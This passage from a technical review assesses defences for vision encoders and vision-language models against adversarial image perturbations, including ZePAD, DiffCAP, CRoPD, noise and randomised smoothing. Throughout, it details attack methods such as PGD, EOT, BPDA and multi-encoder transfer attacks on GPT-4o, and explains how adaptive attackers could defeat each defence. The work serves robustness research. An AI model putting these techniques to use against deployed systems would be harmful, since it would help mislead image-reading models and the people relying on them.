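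Lei and colleagues expect the local encoder to be more confident on clean images and the robust encoders to be more confident on attacked ones. They derive the first claim but only assert the second. The confidence rule also adds little in practice. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five pretraining methods, it gave 77.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.8% for a plain average of the three classifiers. Weighting the classifiers by entropy, another measure of certainty, gave only 25.8%. Certainty is evidently a poor guide to which classifier to trust unless the formula suits the attack.

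### Results across pretraining methods and tasks

The main test used 11 pretraining methods and six datasets, with the AdvEncoder attack at 10/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. "Same task" means the adversarial fine-tuning used the dataset in that row, and "CIFAR-10" means it used CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | ZePAD same task, clean | ZePAD same task, attacked | ZePAD CIFAR-10, clean | ZePAD CIFAR-10, attacked |
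|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6 | 52.0 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 73.2 |
| Animals10 | 88.5 | 54.2 | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 73.9 |
| GTSRB | 79.2 | 17.2 | 94.5 | 74.9 | 83.3 | 55.0 |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
| SVHN | 66.4 | 13.1 | 94.6 | 87.0 | 77.1 | 59.5 |

A single round of adversarial fine-tuning carries over to other tasks, as Lei and colleagues claim. It loses nothing on STL10, whose classes closely resemble CIFAR-10's, but under attack it loses 20 points on traffic signs and 27 on house numbers. A developer with one unusual task would still do better to fine-tune for that task.

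The large gains on clean images probably come from the extra training on local data. On SVHN, the undefended system classifies house numbers with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, while ZePAD adds one trained on house numbers. The clean gain shrinks from 28 points to 11 when the fine-tuning uses CIFAR-10. Fully fine-tuning the original encoder on SVHN might produce as large a gain without any defence. Where the undefended encoder already suits the task, ZePAD sometimes lowers clean accuracy slightly. With SupCon, one of the 11 pretraining methods, it falls from 96.2% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10, so the "zero-sacrifice" claim holds only on average.

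Lei and colleagues also tested ZePAD with one component removed at a time, using a DINO encoder and the Animals10 dataset after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the undefended classifier kept 35.5% accuracy and the full ZePAD kept 74.7%. The three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning kept 59.4%, so more than half of the gain came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted. Removing the second robust encoder lowered accuracy to 70.4%, a drop of only about four points.

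### Attackers that ZePAD has not faced

In the main test, the attacker knows how the protected encoder was pretrained but not which encoders the developer has added. Lei and colleagues also ran what they call a white-box test, in which the attacker has both public encoders but not the locally trained one. The attacker therefore has less than the full access assumed in a task-level attack.

ZePAD's average accuracy under this supposedly stronger attack was higher than in the main test on four of the six datasets, including GTSRB, where it was 80.7% instead of 74.9%. The encoder pairs were different, which may explain part of this. But an attacker can ignore extra information, so a well-designed attack should not get weaker with more of it, and this one probably made poor use of the second encoder. Some pairs also gave little protection. Accuracy on ImageNet20 fell to 30.8% with SwAV and MoCo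 v2+.

All five attacks in the study are universal. PGD on the individual image, which most tests of FARE use in some form, is much harder to resist, and a developer should expect it from anyone with time to prepare a particular picture. In Lei and colleagues' pseudocode, a generator also produces the attacked training images only once, before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning would then lack the main strength of ordinary adversarial training, which is that the encoder trains on new attacks against its updated weights. Gen-AF's pseudocode has the same weakness.

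An adaptive attacker who obtained all three encoders could exploit the confidence rule. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker makes the local classifier assign "truck" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5. The classifier's confidence rises to 4.31 and its weight to 0.57, and "truck" wins even though both robust classifiers still predict "cat". The local encoder has had no adversarial training, so PGD could probably achieve this easily. ZePAD's protection may therefore depend on keeping that encoder secret.

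The tests cover image retrieval as well as classification. On SVHN, ZePAD raised retrieval accuracy under attack from 57.8% to 78.0%. Lei and colleagues leave detection and segmentation to later work and do not test a vision-language model. A vote between classifiers has no direct equivalent in LLaVA, because its language model needs one set of patch embeddings from an encoder it was trained with.

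Lei and colleagues used two fine-tuned CLIP encoders as the robust pair and report 92.1% accuracy under attack on STL10. But the undefended scores in the comparison are those of the small ResNet18 encoders, which suggests that the attacker made the perturbations on those networks. If so, the test shows that CLIP resists perturbations made on ResNet18, but not whether it resists perturbations made on CLIP itself, which is what a developer who has inherited CLIP needs to know.

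### The price of running three encoders

On an RTX 4090 graphics processor, ZePAD took 0.0714 seconds to process a batch of 256 images, 32% longer than the 0.0542 seconds for one encoder. Memory use rose from 67 to 157 megabytes. The time increase is small partly because ResNet18 is tiny and the processor has capacity to spare. Three copies of a large vision transformer would need about three times the computation of one and would probably take correspondingly longer.

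ZePAD also takes more training to prepare than Gen-AF, since the developer has to fine-tune two encoders adversarially and train a third from scratch. Lei and colleagues argue that ZePAD needs less training overall once a developer has more tasks than ZePAD has branches, because Gen-AF would need a new adversarial run for each task. That comparison assumes the developer accepts the lower robustness that comes from reusing a defence fine-tuned on another task.

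### VEAttack and the patch embeddings

Instead of adding encoders, a developer might replace the public encoder with one that attackers do not have. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an attack paper, but it provides useful evidence on this option. VEAttack runs PGD on the encoder alone to lower the cosine similarity between clean and attacked patch embeddings. It targets only the patch embeddings that the encoder passes on, whereas Patch Representation Misalignment targets those in every layer.

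Mei and colleagues prove that such an attack must change the language model's input if the connector is a single matrix $W$. When the patch embeddings move by a distance $d$, the connector's output moves by at least $\sigma d$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. This guarantee strictly covers only the original LLaVA, because LLaVA-1.5's connector is not a single matrix. They measured $\sigma \approx 0.6$ in LLaVA-1.5, so if the guarantee held there, a movement of 10 at the encoder would become at least 6 after the connector. The guarantee also does not establish whether the model's answer changes.

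Another reason an attack on the class token is weaker is that it moves the patch embeddings much less than the class token. If attention is spread almost evenly, each of $n$ patches contributes only about $1/n$ to the class token, and the attack moves all the patch embeddings by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as it moves the class token. For 256 patches this is 3/16, or 0.19. The calculation covers a single layer and assumes even attention, but the experimental results are consistent with it. At 4/255, attacking the class token lowered LLaVA's captioning score on COCO from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking the patches lowered it to 7.1. On VQAv2, the patch attack lowered accuracy to 38.4%, while the staged task-level attack in the FARE experiment lowered it to zero.

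### Does a different encoder keep attacks out?

Mei and colleagues made perturbations using one encoder and tested them on systems that use a different one. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions. MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL are vision-language models whose encoders differ from the CLIP ViT-L/14 in LLaVA.

| System (its encoder) | Budget | Clean | Made on CLIP | Made on TeCoA⁴ | Made on FARE⁴ |
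|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | 8/255 | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (TeCoA⁴) | 8/255 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (FARE⁴) | 8/255 | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 (BLIP-2) | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (its own) | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL (CLIP bigG) | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 | 102.7 | 101.4 |

A different encoder protects well against an attacker who uses ordinary CLIP. Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 keep about 95% of their clean scores even at a perturbation size of 16/255. They keep only 73% and 67% when the attacker uses FARE⁴, a robust encoder. Mei and colleagues explain that a robust encoder ignores faint patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that other encoders also rely on. Publishing robust encoders therefore gives attackers better tools against systems that use other encoders.

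These results also include attacks made on robust encoders, which the 2024 transfer test of FARE lacked. Perturbations made on FARE⁴ cut the score of LLaVA with FARE⁴ by about half, and those made on TeCoA⁴ cut it by three quarters. An attack on the target's own encoder should normally work best, so the search on FARE⁴ probably stopped well short of the most damaging perturbation. Both encoders are public, so an attacker could use either, and the lower score of 25.1 from the TeCoA⁴ attack is the better estimate of FARE⁴'s robustness.

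Mei and colleagues then tested transfer in the opposite direction, using the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 to make perturbations. These hardly affected any other system. LLaVA scored 119.4 on images made with Qwen-VL's encoder and 114.5 on those made with mPLUG-Owl2's. Mei and colleagues suggest that training on a system's own data gives an encoder specialised features, and they support this with a plot in which the patch embeddings of three encoders form separate clusters. However, separately trained encoders can store the same information in different coordinates, so the clusters would appear whether or not the features were specialised. Qwen-VL's encoder is also much larger than LLaVA's, so the experiment cannot show whether size or retraining explains the weak transfer.

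Neither encoder is hard to attack for someone who has its weights. Perturbations made on mPLUG-Owl2's own encoder lowered that model's score to 9.1, and those made on Qwen-VL's encoder lowered Qwen-VL's score to 19.3. Retraining leaves an encoder vulnerable, but an attacker who has only the old encoder may not be able to exploit the new one. A developer who publishes the new weights, as the makers of both models did, loses this protection.

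### Attacks built on several encoders

Attackers who do not know the target's encoder can look for a perturbation that fools several public encoders at once, since it may also fool the unknown one. Mei and colleagues think researchers combine general-purpose encoders such as CLIP for this purpose partly because attacks transfer poorly from specialised ones. Li and colleagues published one such attack, M-Attack, in 2025. They claim a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, whose encoders OpenAI has not disclosed. Newer models may respond differently, but the claim is strong evidence against relying on secrecy alone.

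These attacks usually need larger perturbations. Across 500 images, Mei and colleagues measured an average straight-line distance between the pixel values of clean and attacked images of 15.3 for M-Attack and 4.4 for VEAttack. M-Attack sometimes left visible traces, such as shapes resembling words in a sky. These attacks often fail when the perturbation must be small, so an attacker facing a private encoder has to change the image more visibly, which matters most where a person looks at the images.

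Combined attacks are also the natural test for ZePAD. Lei and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly guess which two public encoders a developer has chosen, but the attacker does not need to guess if one perturbation can fool most of the popular encoders. A test that optimises each image against a dozen of them, some adversarially trained, would show how much of ZePAD's protection comes from robustness and how much from the attacker not knowing which encoders are in use.

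## Can randomising or cleaning the image stop the attack?

A developer can alter each image before it reaches the encoder, without changing any weights. Adding noise, resizing and compressing take the least compute, while a generative model can go further and regenerate the image. These methods undo most perturbations that an attacker computed without anticipating them. There is much weaker evidence that they work against an attacker who did anticipate them, and the proofs examined below cover only perturbations far smaller than those in the usual tests.

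### Why a small disturbance can undo an attack

An adversarial perturbation consists of many tiny changes that all push the embedding the same way. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In a crude model, a feature is the sum of all these values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each value by up to four steps moves every value in the direction of its weight, which shifts the feature by 4 × 150,528 ≈ 602,000. Random noise with a standard deviation of four steps mostly cancels out and shifts the feature by only about 4 × √150,528 ≈ 1,550. This is why noise as strong as the attack hardly changes a clean image's embedding.

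In this model, noise would not remove the attack either, because the feature would still be off by about 602,000. Noise can help only because a real encoder is not linear. The effect of a pixel depends on which of the network's units are active, and the attacker has tuned the perturbation to one exact image. Noise changes which units are active, so many of the perturbation's tiny changes no longer push the feature in the intended direction.

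Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. If an attack adds +4 and −4 to alternate pixels, halving the image's width and height averages two of each in every block of four, and the changes cancel out. But if the attack adds +4 to the whole block, the average also rises by 4 and the change survives. Hu and colleagues used random resizing during the attack, which favours changes that survive resizing.

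JPEG compression represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed number. Suppose that number is 20. If the attack raises a pattern's strength from 0 to 8, rounding returns it to 0. If the attack raises it from 6 to 14, the 14 rounds to 20, whereas the original 6 would have rounded to 0, so compression enlarges the change from 8 to 20. Compression should therefore work best against small perturbations.

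Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, report results that fit this expectation. They put JPEG-DL, a trainable version of JPEG compression, in front of LLaVA-1.5. With compression, the COCO captioning score was 113.3 on clean images and 106.4 under attack at 2/255, but fell to 77.2 at 4/255. Without compression, the score at 4/255 was 3.1. The attacker did not know about the compression.

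### Noise in front of LLaVA

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested the simplest of these defences, adding uniform or Gaussian noise to each image before LLaVA with ordinary CLIP processed it. Without noise, APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 reduced the average captioning score to 1.1 and accuracy on questions to zero. They report that noise raised both to "levels comparable with robust models" and left clean performance largely intact. However, they show the scores only as graphs, and the comparison is vague because the robust encoders in the same study averaged from 7 to 44 on captions under this attack.

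In the same study, strong noise only partly undid the attack's effect on the features that LLaVA's connector passes to the language model. The average cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of its clean original was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with strong noise, corresponding to angles of about 58 and 45 degrees. The noise itself may account for some of the remaining difference, because it would also move the features of a clean image.

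Noise moved the features of attacked images much further than those of clean images. Malik and colleagues explain this by saying that training on hundreds of millions of photographs gives CLIP broad regions in which similar images have similar features, so a little noise doesn't move a clean photograph out of its region. They say the attack pushes the image into a narrow region where the features are unstable, and noise easily knocks it out again. The similarity measurements support the claim that the features move back towards the original, but they don't test the explanation about regions.

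Noise brought only small gains to their adversarially tuned model with AdvXLCLIP-L, whose attacked and clean features were already close together.

Changing the prompt instead of the image helped much less. Malik and colleagues tried prompts that told LLaVA the image might be adversarial or certainly was, and prompts that began with random characters or sentences. These helped ordinary LLaVA only marginally under APGD-Ensemble, although an earlier study had found that such prompts improved robustness under a single APGD run. This would be expected if the embedding no longer describes the original picture, since a warning in the prompt cannot restore the lost information.

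### Gradient masking

A defence can also raise the score under attack merely by making the attack malfunction. In gradient masking, the defence hides the gradient that PGD follows, so PGD stops making progress even though damaging images still exist within the budget.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 109, 110 and 111 all become 96, so the gradient at 110 is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. But 114 becomes 128, so an attacker who raised the pixel from 110 to 114 would change the encoder's input by 32, compared with 4 without the defence.

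Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in 2018 to solve this problem. The attacker runs the defence normally when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the defence left the pixel unchanged. The gradient then shows whether raising the pixel's value would help, and the attack can push the value past 112, where the rounded value jumps.

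Random noise causes a different problem. Each draw gives a slightly different gradient, and a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by looking for a perturbation that works on average over the noise $n$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(x+\delta+n)\big]$$

In practice, the attacker draws $K$ samples of the noise, computes the gradient for each and moves the image along the average gradient. The same method works for random resizing or any other random change.

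Averaging over more draws makes the attacker's gradient estimate much more reliable. Suppose the true average gradient at some pixel is 0.1, and the gradients from single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the correct sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is correct 84% of the time. But a 100-step attack with 100 draws per step takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes through the whole model. Researchers with limited computing time therefore have an incentive to use fewer draws, which makes the defence look better.

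### How far noise survives an attacker who expects it

Malik and colleagues included EOT in APGD-Ensemble, with a range of noise that covered what the defence used. They report that adding noise still substantially improved LLaVA's scores on captioning and question answering. The gain therefore does not depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence.

They say, though, that the result does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence in what they call a black-box setting. The label is misleading, because the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of what happens to the image at run time.

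A fully adaptive attacker would probably have no advantage over the EOT attacker, because added noise does not block the gradient and averaging over enough draws is already the natural adaptive attack. Malik and colleagues say only that they averaged over multiple noisy versions of the image. A more informative test would keep increasing the number of draws to see whether LLaVA's score stops falling. If the score levelled off well above zero, the noise would be providing real protection, but if it kept falling, the reported gain would mostly reflect how much computation the attacker had used.

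Randomness also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If an attacked image misleads the system on 5% of random draws, 20 submissions give a 64% chance of at least one success. This matters little for a captioning service, but it could be a problem for a filter that has to reject the image every time.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Nie and colleagues used one as a defence in 2022, in a method called DiffPure. It first adds enough noise to drown the perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. With pixel values $x$ and random noise $n$ of standard deviation 1, the noisy image at time $t$ is

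$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,n$$

where $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at $t = 1$, when only noise is left. DiffPure stops at a fixed time, 0.075 for attacks of the usual kind. With the noise schedule that Fu and colleagues use, and pixels scaled from −1 to 1 as is common for diffusion models, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 33 steps on the 0–255 scale. That is eight times the size of a perturbation at 4/255. It also hides fine detail, which the diffusion model has to reinvent.

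Fu and colleagues designed DiffCAP to add no more noise than each image needs. It adds noise in small steps and embeds the image with a CLIP encoder after each one. Once two consecutive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops and passes the noisy image to the diffusion model. To set this threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores appeared to come from the same distribution, then used the clean images' average score.

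DiffCAP usually stops well before DiffPure's fixed time. On OpenFlamingo's COCO images, DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure about 2.3. The choice of CLIP encoder for the stopping rule hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 80.9% and 82.5% across five encoders on Caltech101 under attack at 4/255.

They tested the methods on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo with the same kind of staged attack as in the 2024 FARE experiment. The table shows the LLaVA results, with CIDEr scores for COCO and percentage accuracy for the questions.

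| Cleaning method | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 68.8 | 45.8 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

With either diffusion method, LLaVA does almost equally well on clean and attacked images. Both methods evidently remove the perturbation, but the cleaning itself lowers accuracy, most of all on TextVQA, where LLaVA loses nearly half of its clean accuracy with DiffPure. A diffusion model can redraw a dog's fur plausibly after noise has blurred it, but if it redraws a blurred word with slightly wrong letters, LLaVA can no longer read the answer.

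DiffCAP's clean COCO score appears higher than the undefended one, but the undefended scores are the same as those Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, while DiffCAP's come from a new random sample of 500 images. In a later experiment by Fu and colleagues, LLaVA scored 125.9 without DiffCAP and 122.2 with it. Accuracy on TextVQA fell by about a third, from 36.9% to 25.1%, which is a somewhat larger loss than with FARE⁴.

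DiffCAP also worked against targeted attacks on MiniGPT-4, a 13-billion-parameter model. The attacks, from an earlier method called AttackVLM, tried to make the model's answers match a chosen caption. Fu and colleagues used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar the answers were to the caption. The similarity averaged 0.42 on clean images, 0.73 under the simpler attack and 0.47 after DiffCAP cleaned the attacked images.

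### The comparison with robust encoders

Fu and colleagues claim that DiffCAP outperforms existing defences by a wide margin, scoring 116.9 on attacked COCO images compared with 40.9 for FARE⁴. The FARE⁴ score is the same as the one from 2024, when the attacker had access to the complete system, including the robust encoder. The attacker in the DiffCAP test had LLaVA's gradients but did not know that the images would be cleaned.

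A fairer comparison uses another result from the 2024 study, in which LLaVA with FARE⁴ scored 105.3 on images that Schlarmann and colleagues had attacked through the undefended LLaVA at 4/255. DiffCAP's lead over FARE⁴ against an attacker who ignores the defence is therefore about 12 points instead of 76, and most of it probably reflects FARE⁴'s lower score on clean images. On this evidence, DiffCAP is the better choice for tasks other than reading text if a developer expects only such attackers and can accept an extra second per image.

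### DiffCAP against an attacker who knows about it

DiffCAP is difficult to test against an informed attacker. Its noise is random, its stopping time depends on the image, and its diffusion model runs many times in succession, so an exact gradient takes a lot of memory and computation. Fu and colleagues attacked it using BPDA, with and without EOT, at a budget of 8/255. LLaVA with DiffCAP still scored 115.9 on COCO under BPDA alone and 114.9 with EOT, which averages over the noise, compared with 122.2 on clean images. The largest loss under BPDA alone was on OpenFlamingo's COCO captions, where the score fell from 92.4 to 79.9.

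Two results suggest that these attacks were too weak to show much. Undefended LLaVA still scored 11.3 on COCO under plain APGD at 8/255, whereas the staged attack had cut its score to 3.1 at half that budget. It also kept 23.4% accuracy on VQAv2. In the re-test by Malik and colleagues, a single APGD run left similar accuracy, while APGD-Ensemble reduced it to zero. The adaptive attacks on DiffCAP were therefore probably built on something like the single run.

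The images made with BPDA also did far more harm to undefended LLaVA than to the defended system they were meant for, lowering undefended LLaVA's COCO score from 125.9 to 21.9. The attack seems to have produced ordinary perturbations, which the cleaning removed, rather than perturbations that exploited the cleaning. Adding EOT, which averages over the noise, should have made the attack stronger, yet the defended system did better when it was added in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

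Fu and colleagues see the failure of these approximate gradients as a strength, and attribute it to DiffCAP adapting the noise to each image. But a defence that defeats approximate gradients may only be masking the true ones. Fu and colleagues also point out that adaptive attacks take prohibitively long. That somewhat deters an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images, but someone preparing a single important image can let the attack run for days. A convincing test would compute the gradient through every step of the diffusion model, average it over many random draws, and start from APGD-Ensemble.

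The theory behind the stopping rule does not show that the defence works either. According to one theorem in the DiffCAP paper, the embedding changes less and less as noise is added, but this assumes that each step uses the same random pattern, only stronger. If the method draws fresh noise each time, as its cumulative design suggests, the theorem does not cover it. An embedding can also stop changing because the noise has completely obscured the picture, so a stable embedding does not prove that the original meaning has returned.

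### CRoPD and the trained auto-encoder

An auto-encoder can clean an image without any randomness to average over. Its encoder $E$ compresses the image into a code, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from that code. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train an auto-encoder to clean images for a large encoder, without using the large encoder during this training. Their method, CRoPD, is therefore meant for developers who cannot afford to train the large encoder adversarially.

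Liu and colleagues prove that training an auto-encoder simply to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one can fail completely. They construct a case in which the reconstruction is almost perfect but the classifier behind it is still easy to mislead. An auto-encoder that returns every image unchanged illustrates the problem. It rebuilds clean images perfectly, and on an image attacked at 4/255, its average squared error per pixel value is tiny, at most (4/255)² ≈ 0.00025. But it passes on the whole perturbation, so the classifier fails just as it would have without any cleaning.

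CRoPD therefore adds a term that compares codes:

$$\min_{E,D}\;\sum_x \Big[\|D(E(x)) - x\|^2 + \lambda \max_{x'} \ell_{\text{con}}\big(E(x'), E(x)\big)\Big]$$

The contrastive loss $\ell_{\text{con}}$ is low when the code of the attacked image $x'$ is similar to the code of its clean original and the codes of different images are dissimilar. Neither term needs labels. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness and less on faithful reconstruction.

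A theorem in the same paper links this loss to the robustness of a classifier that uses the codes. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are the classifier's average losses on attacked and clean images, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; M_C\sqrt{2 - 2\tau\big(\ln(M+1) - L_{\text{con}}\big)}$$

Here $L_{\text{con}}$ is the average contrastive loss, $M$ is the number of other images in the comparison, $\tau$ is a scale like the one in CLIP's loss, and $M_C$ is the most that the classifier's loss can change when the code moves by one unit. The term $\tau(\ln(M+1) - L_{\text{con}})$ acts as a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked code. If both codes have length 1, the square root is the greatest distance between them. With $\tau = 0.5$, $M = 255$ and a contrastive loss of 3.585, the cosine is at least 0.5 × (5.545 − 3.585) = 0.98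 and the distance is at most 0.2. If $M_C$ is 5, the classifier's loss can rise by at most 1.

In CRoPD, however, the code goes through the decoder, the large encoder and the classifier, so $M_C$ has to cover all three. An undefended encoder is vulnerable because a small change in its input can greatly change its output, which makes $M_C$ very large. In the experiments, the contrastive loss also acts on a 128-number summary of the code, while the decoder uses the full code, so two codes can have the same summary and still produce different images. The theorem explains why the extra term might help, but it does not guarantee anything about the system Liu and colleagues built.

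### How well CRoPD works

The experiments use a large ViT-MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, with a linear classifier on top. The attacker uses gradients through the entire system, including the auto-encoder, so this is a stricter test than DiffCAP's main one. The table shows accuracy in per cent for CRoPD and for ARAE, an auto-encoder trained only to reconstruct images under attack. The attack budget is 4/255 for ImagenetTe, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

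| Images | No cleaning, clean | CRoPD, clean | ARAE, PGD | CRoPD, PGD | ARAE, AutoAttack | CRoPD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 79.3 | 7.7 | 40.3 | 13.4 | 66.1 |
| ImagenetTe | 96.9 | 83.8 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

AutoAttack should lower scores more than 20-step PGD does, but on CIFAR-10 CRoPD scores 26 points higher under AutoAttack, so one of the attacks must have worked badly. An attacker can choose whichever works better, so the lower score is the safer estimate. Using the lower scores, CRoPD beats ARAE by 33 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImagenetTe but loses by 5 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to only 0.01 on CIFAR-100, compared with 10 on CIFAR-10, so the contrastive term cannot have had much influence there.

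ARAE is a practical example of the theoretical counterexample, since its reconstructions look sharper than CRoPD's but it scored only 7.7% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN's house numbers, CRoPD scored 95.2% under PGD, almost the same as on clean images. A figure that high is hard to trust without an AutoAttack result on the same dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CRoPD reached only 18.7% under PGD.

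CRoPD lowers accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 and ImagenetTe images by 12 to 13 points. It is also less robust than an adversarially trained encoder, though Liu and colleagues had the resources to make that comparison only on a two-class task, telling aeroplanes from cars. Adversarial training of the whole model gave 95.4% accuracy under PGD, while CRoPD gave 80.3% with an ordinary classifier and 87.0% with an adversarially trained one.

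The auto-encoder's performance also depends on its training images. When it was trained on only half of CIFAR-10's training set, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. An auto-encoder trained on CIFAR-100 gave 10.8% on CIFAR-10, though one trained on CIFAR-10 worked almost as well on CIFAR-100 as one trained on CIFAR-100 itself. The maker of a public encoder therefore could not expect a single CRoPD cleaner to protect every downstream system. These experiments also did not include CLIP or a language model, so CRoPD's effect on a system like LLaVA is unknown.

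### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

All the scores above depend on how hard the attacker searched. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives a guarantee that holds against every attacker, including one who knows the defence. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class wins with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

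$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Length here means the ordinary straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies, for example 2.33 when $p$ is 0.99.

The proof considers the worst case for a given $p$, which is a classifier that separates the winning class from the rest by a flat boundary. The noisy copies fall on the right side with probability $p$ when the image lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the boundary. A perturbation must move the image that whole distance to lower the winning class's probability to one half. Any other classifier with the same $p$ is at least as hard to mislead.

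With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length (4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.09, more than five times the radius. Even a change of 1/255 everywhere has a length of 1.52, so the certificate covers a uniform change of only about three quarters of that size. It does cover changing one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum (a length of 1), but an attacker would not make that change.

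More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier still recognises the picture. To certify a length of 6.09 with $p$ = 0.99, σ would have to be 2.62, more than two and a half times the full range from black to white. With σ at 0.5, the classifier would have to get the class wrong on fewer than one in 10³³ noisy copies, a rate no one could check. The required radius is so large because a budget on each pixel value allows every value to change at once, and the combined length of these changes grows with the size of the image. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 pixels, a change of 4/255 everywhere has a length of 9.13.

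The certificate also takes a lot of computation, because $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, a user needs 688 of them to be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99. A small CLIP encoder can process that many quickly, but if a diffusion model first took 1.1 seconds to denoise each copy, one image would take more than 12 minutes.

### A certificate for CLIP

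Fu and colleagues adapt this result to CLIP's zero-shot classifier in the other theorem behind DiffCAP. They conclude that an attacked image returns to its original class once the diffusion process has added enough noise. In simplified form, the condition is the radius formula solved for σ: the noise, measured relative to the image, must be at least the length of the perturbation divided by $\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

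This guarantees little at the noise levels DiffPure and DiffCAP use. At DiffPure's stopping time of 0.075, which DiffCAP usually does not reach, the noise corresponds to σ ≈ 0.13 on the 0–1 scale. With $p$ = 0.99, the certified radius is then about 0.30, a twentieth of the radius needed to cover an attack at 4/255. To cover that attack, the process would have to continue to about 0.57, when the image keeps only 19% of its original strength and nearly all the rest is noise.

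The theorem assumes that CLIP still favours the correct class by a fixed margin at every noise level, even when the image is almost pure noise, which no classifier can do. It also requires a condition on the noise schedule that the experimental settings do not meet for a perturbation of this length. Finally, the guarantee applies to a vote over many noisy images, while DiffCAP cleans and classifies only one, and the attacked image itself helps determine how much noise is added. DiffCAP's good scores are therefore experimental results that the theorem does not guarantee.

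### Certifying an embedding for a language model

Voting across noisy copies of an image does not work for a model that writes captions, because two copies rarely produce the same sentence. Fu and colleagues suggest that their theorem applies to LLaVA when it is prompted to choose from numbered categories. Each of the hundreds of votes would then take a full pass through the language model.

The alternative is to smooth the embedding. A developer could embed many noisy copies of the image, scale each embedding to length 1 and pass their average to the rest of the system. For any fixed sentence, the cosine with each noisy embedding lies between −1 and 1. The average of such a quantity over Gaussian noise can change by at most

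$$2\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right)$$

when a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the image, because this expression measures how far the two clouds of noisy images fail to overlap. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.1, the average cosine changes by at most 0.16. With a length of 1.52, which corresponds to 1/255 everywhere, the limit is 1.74. At 6.09 it is practically 2, the whole range of a cosine, and the guarantee is empty.

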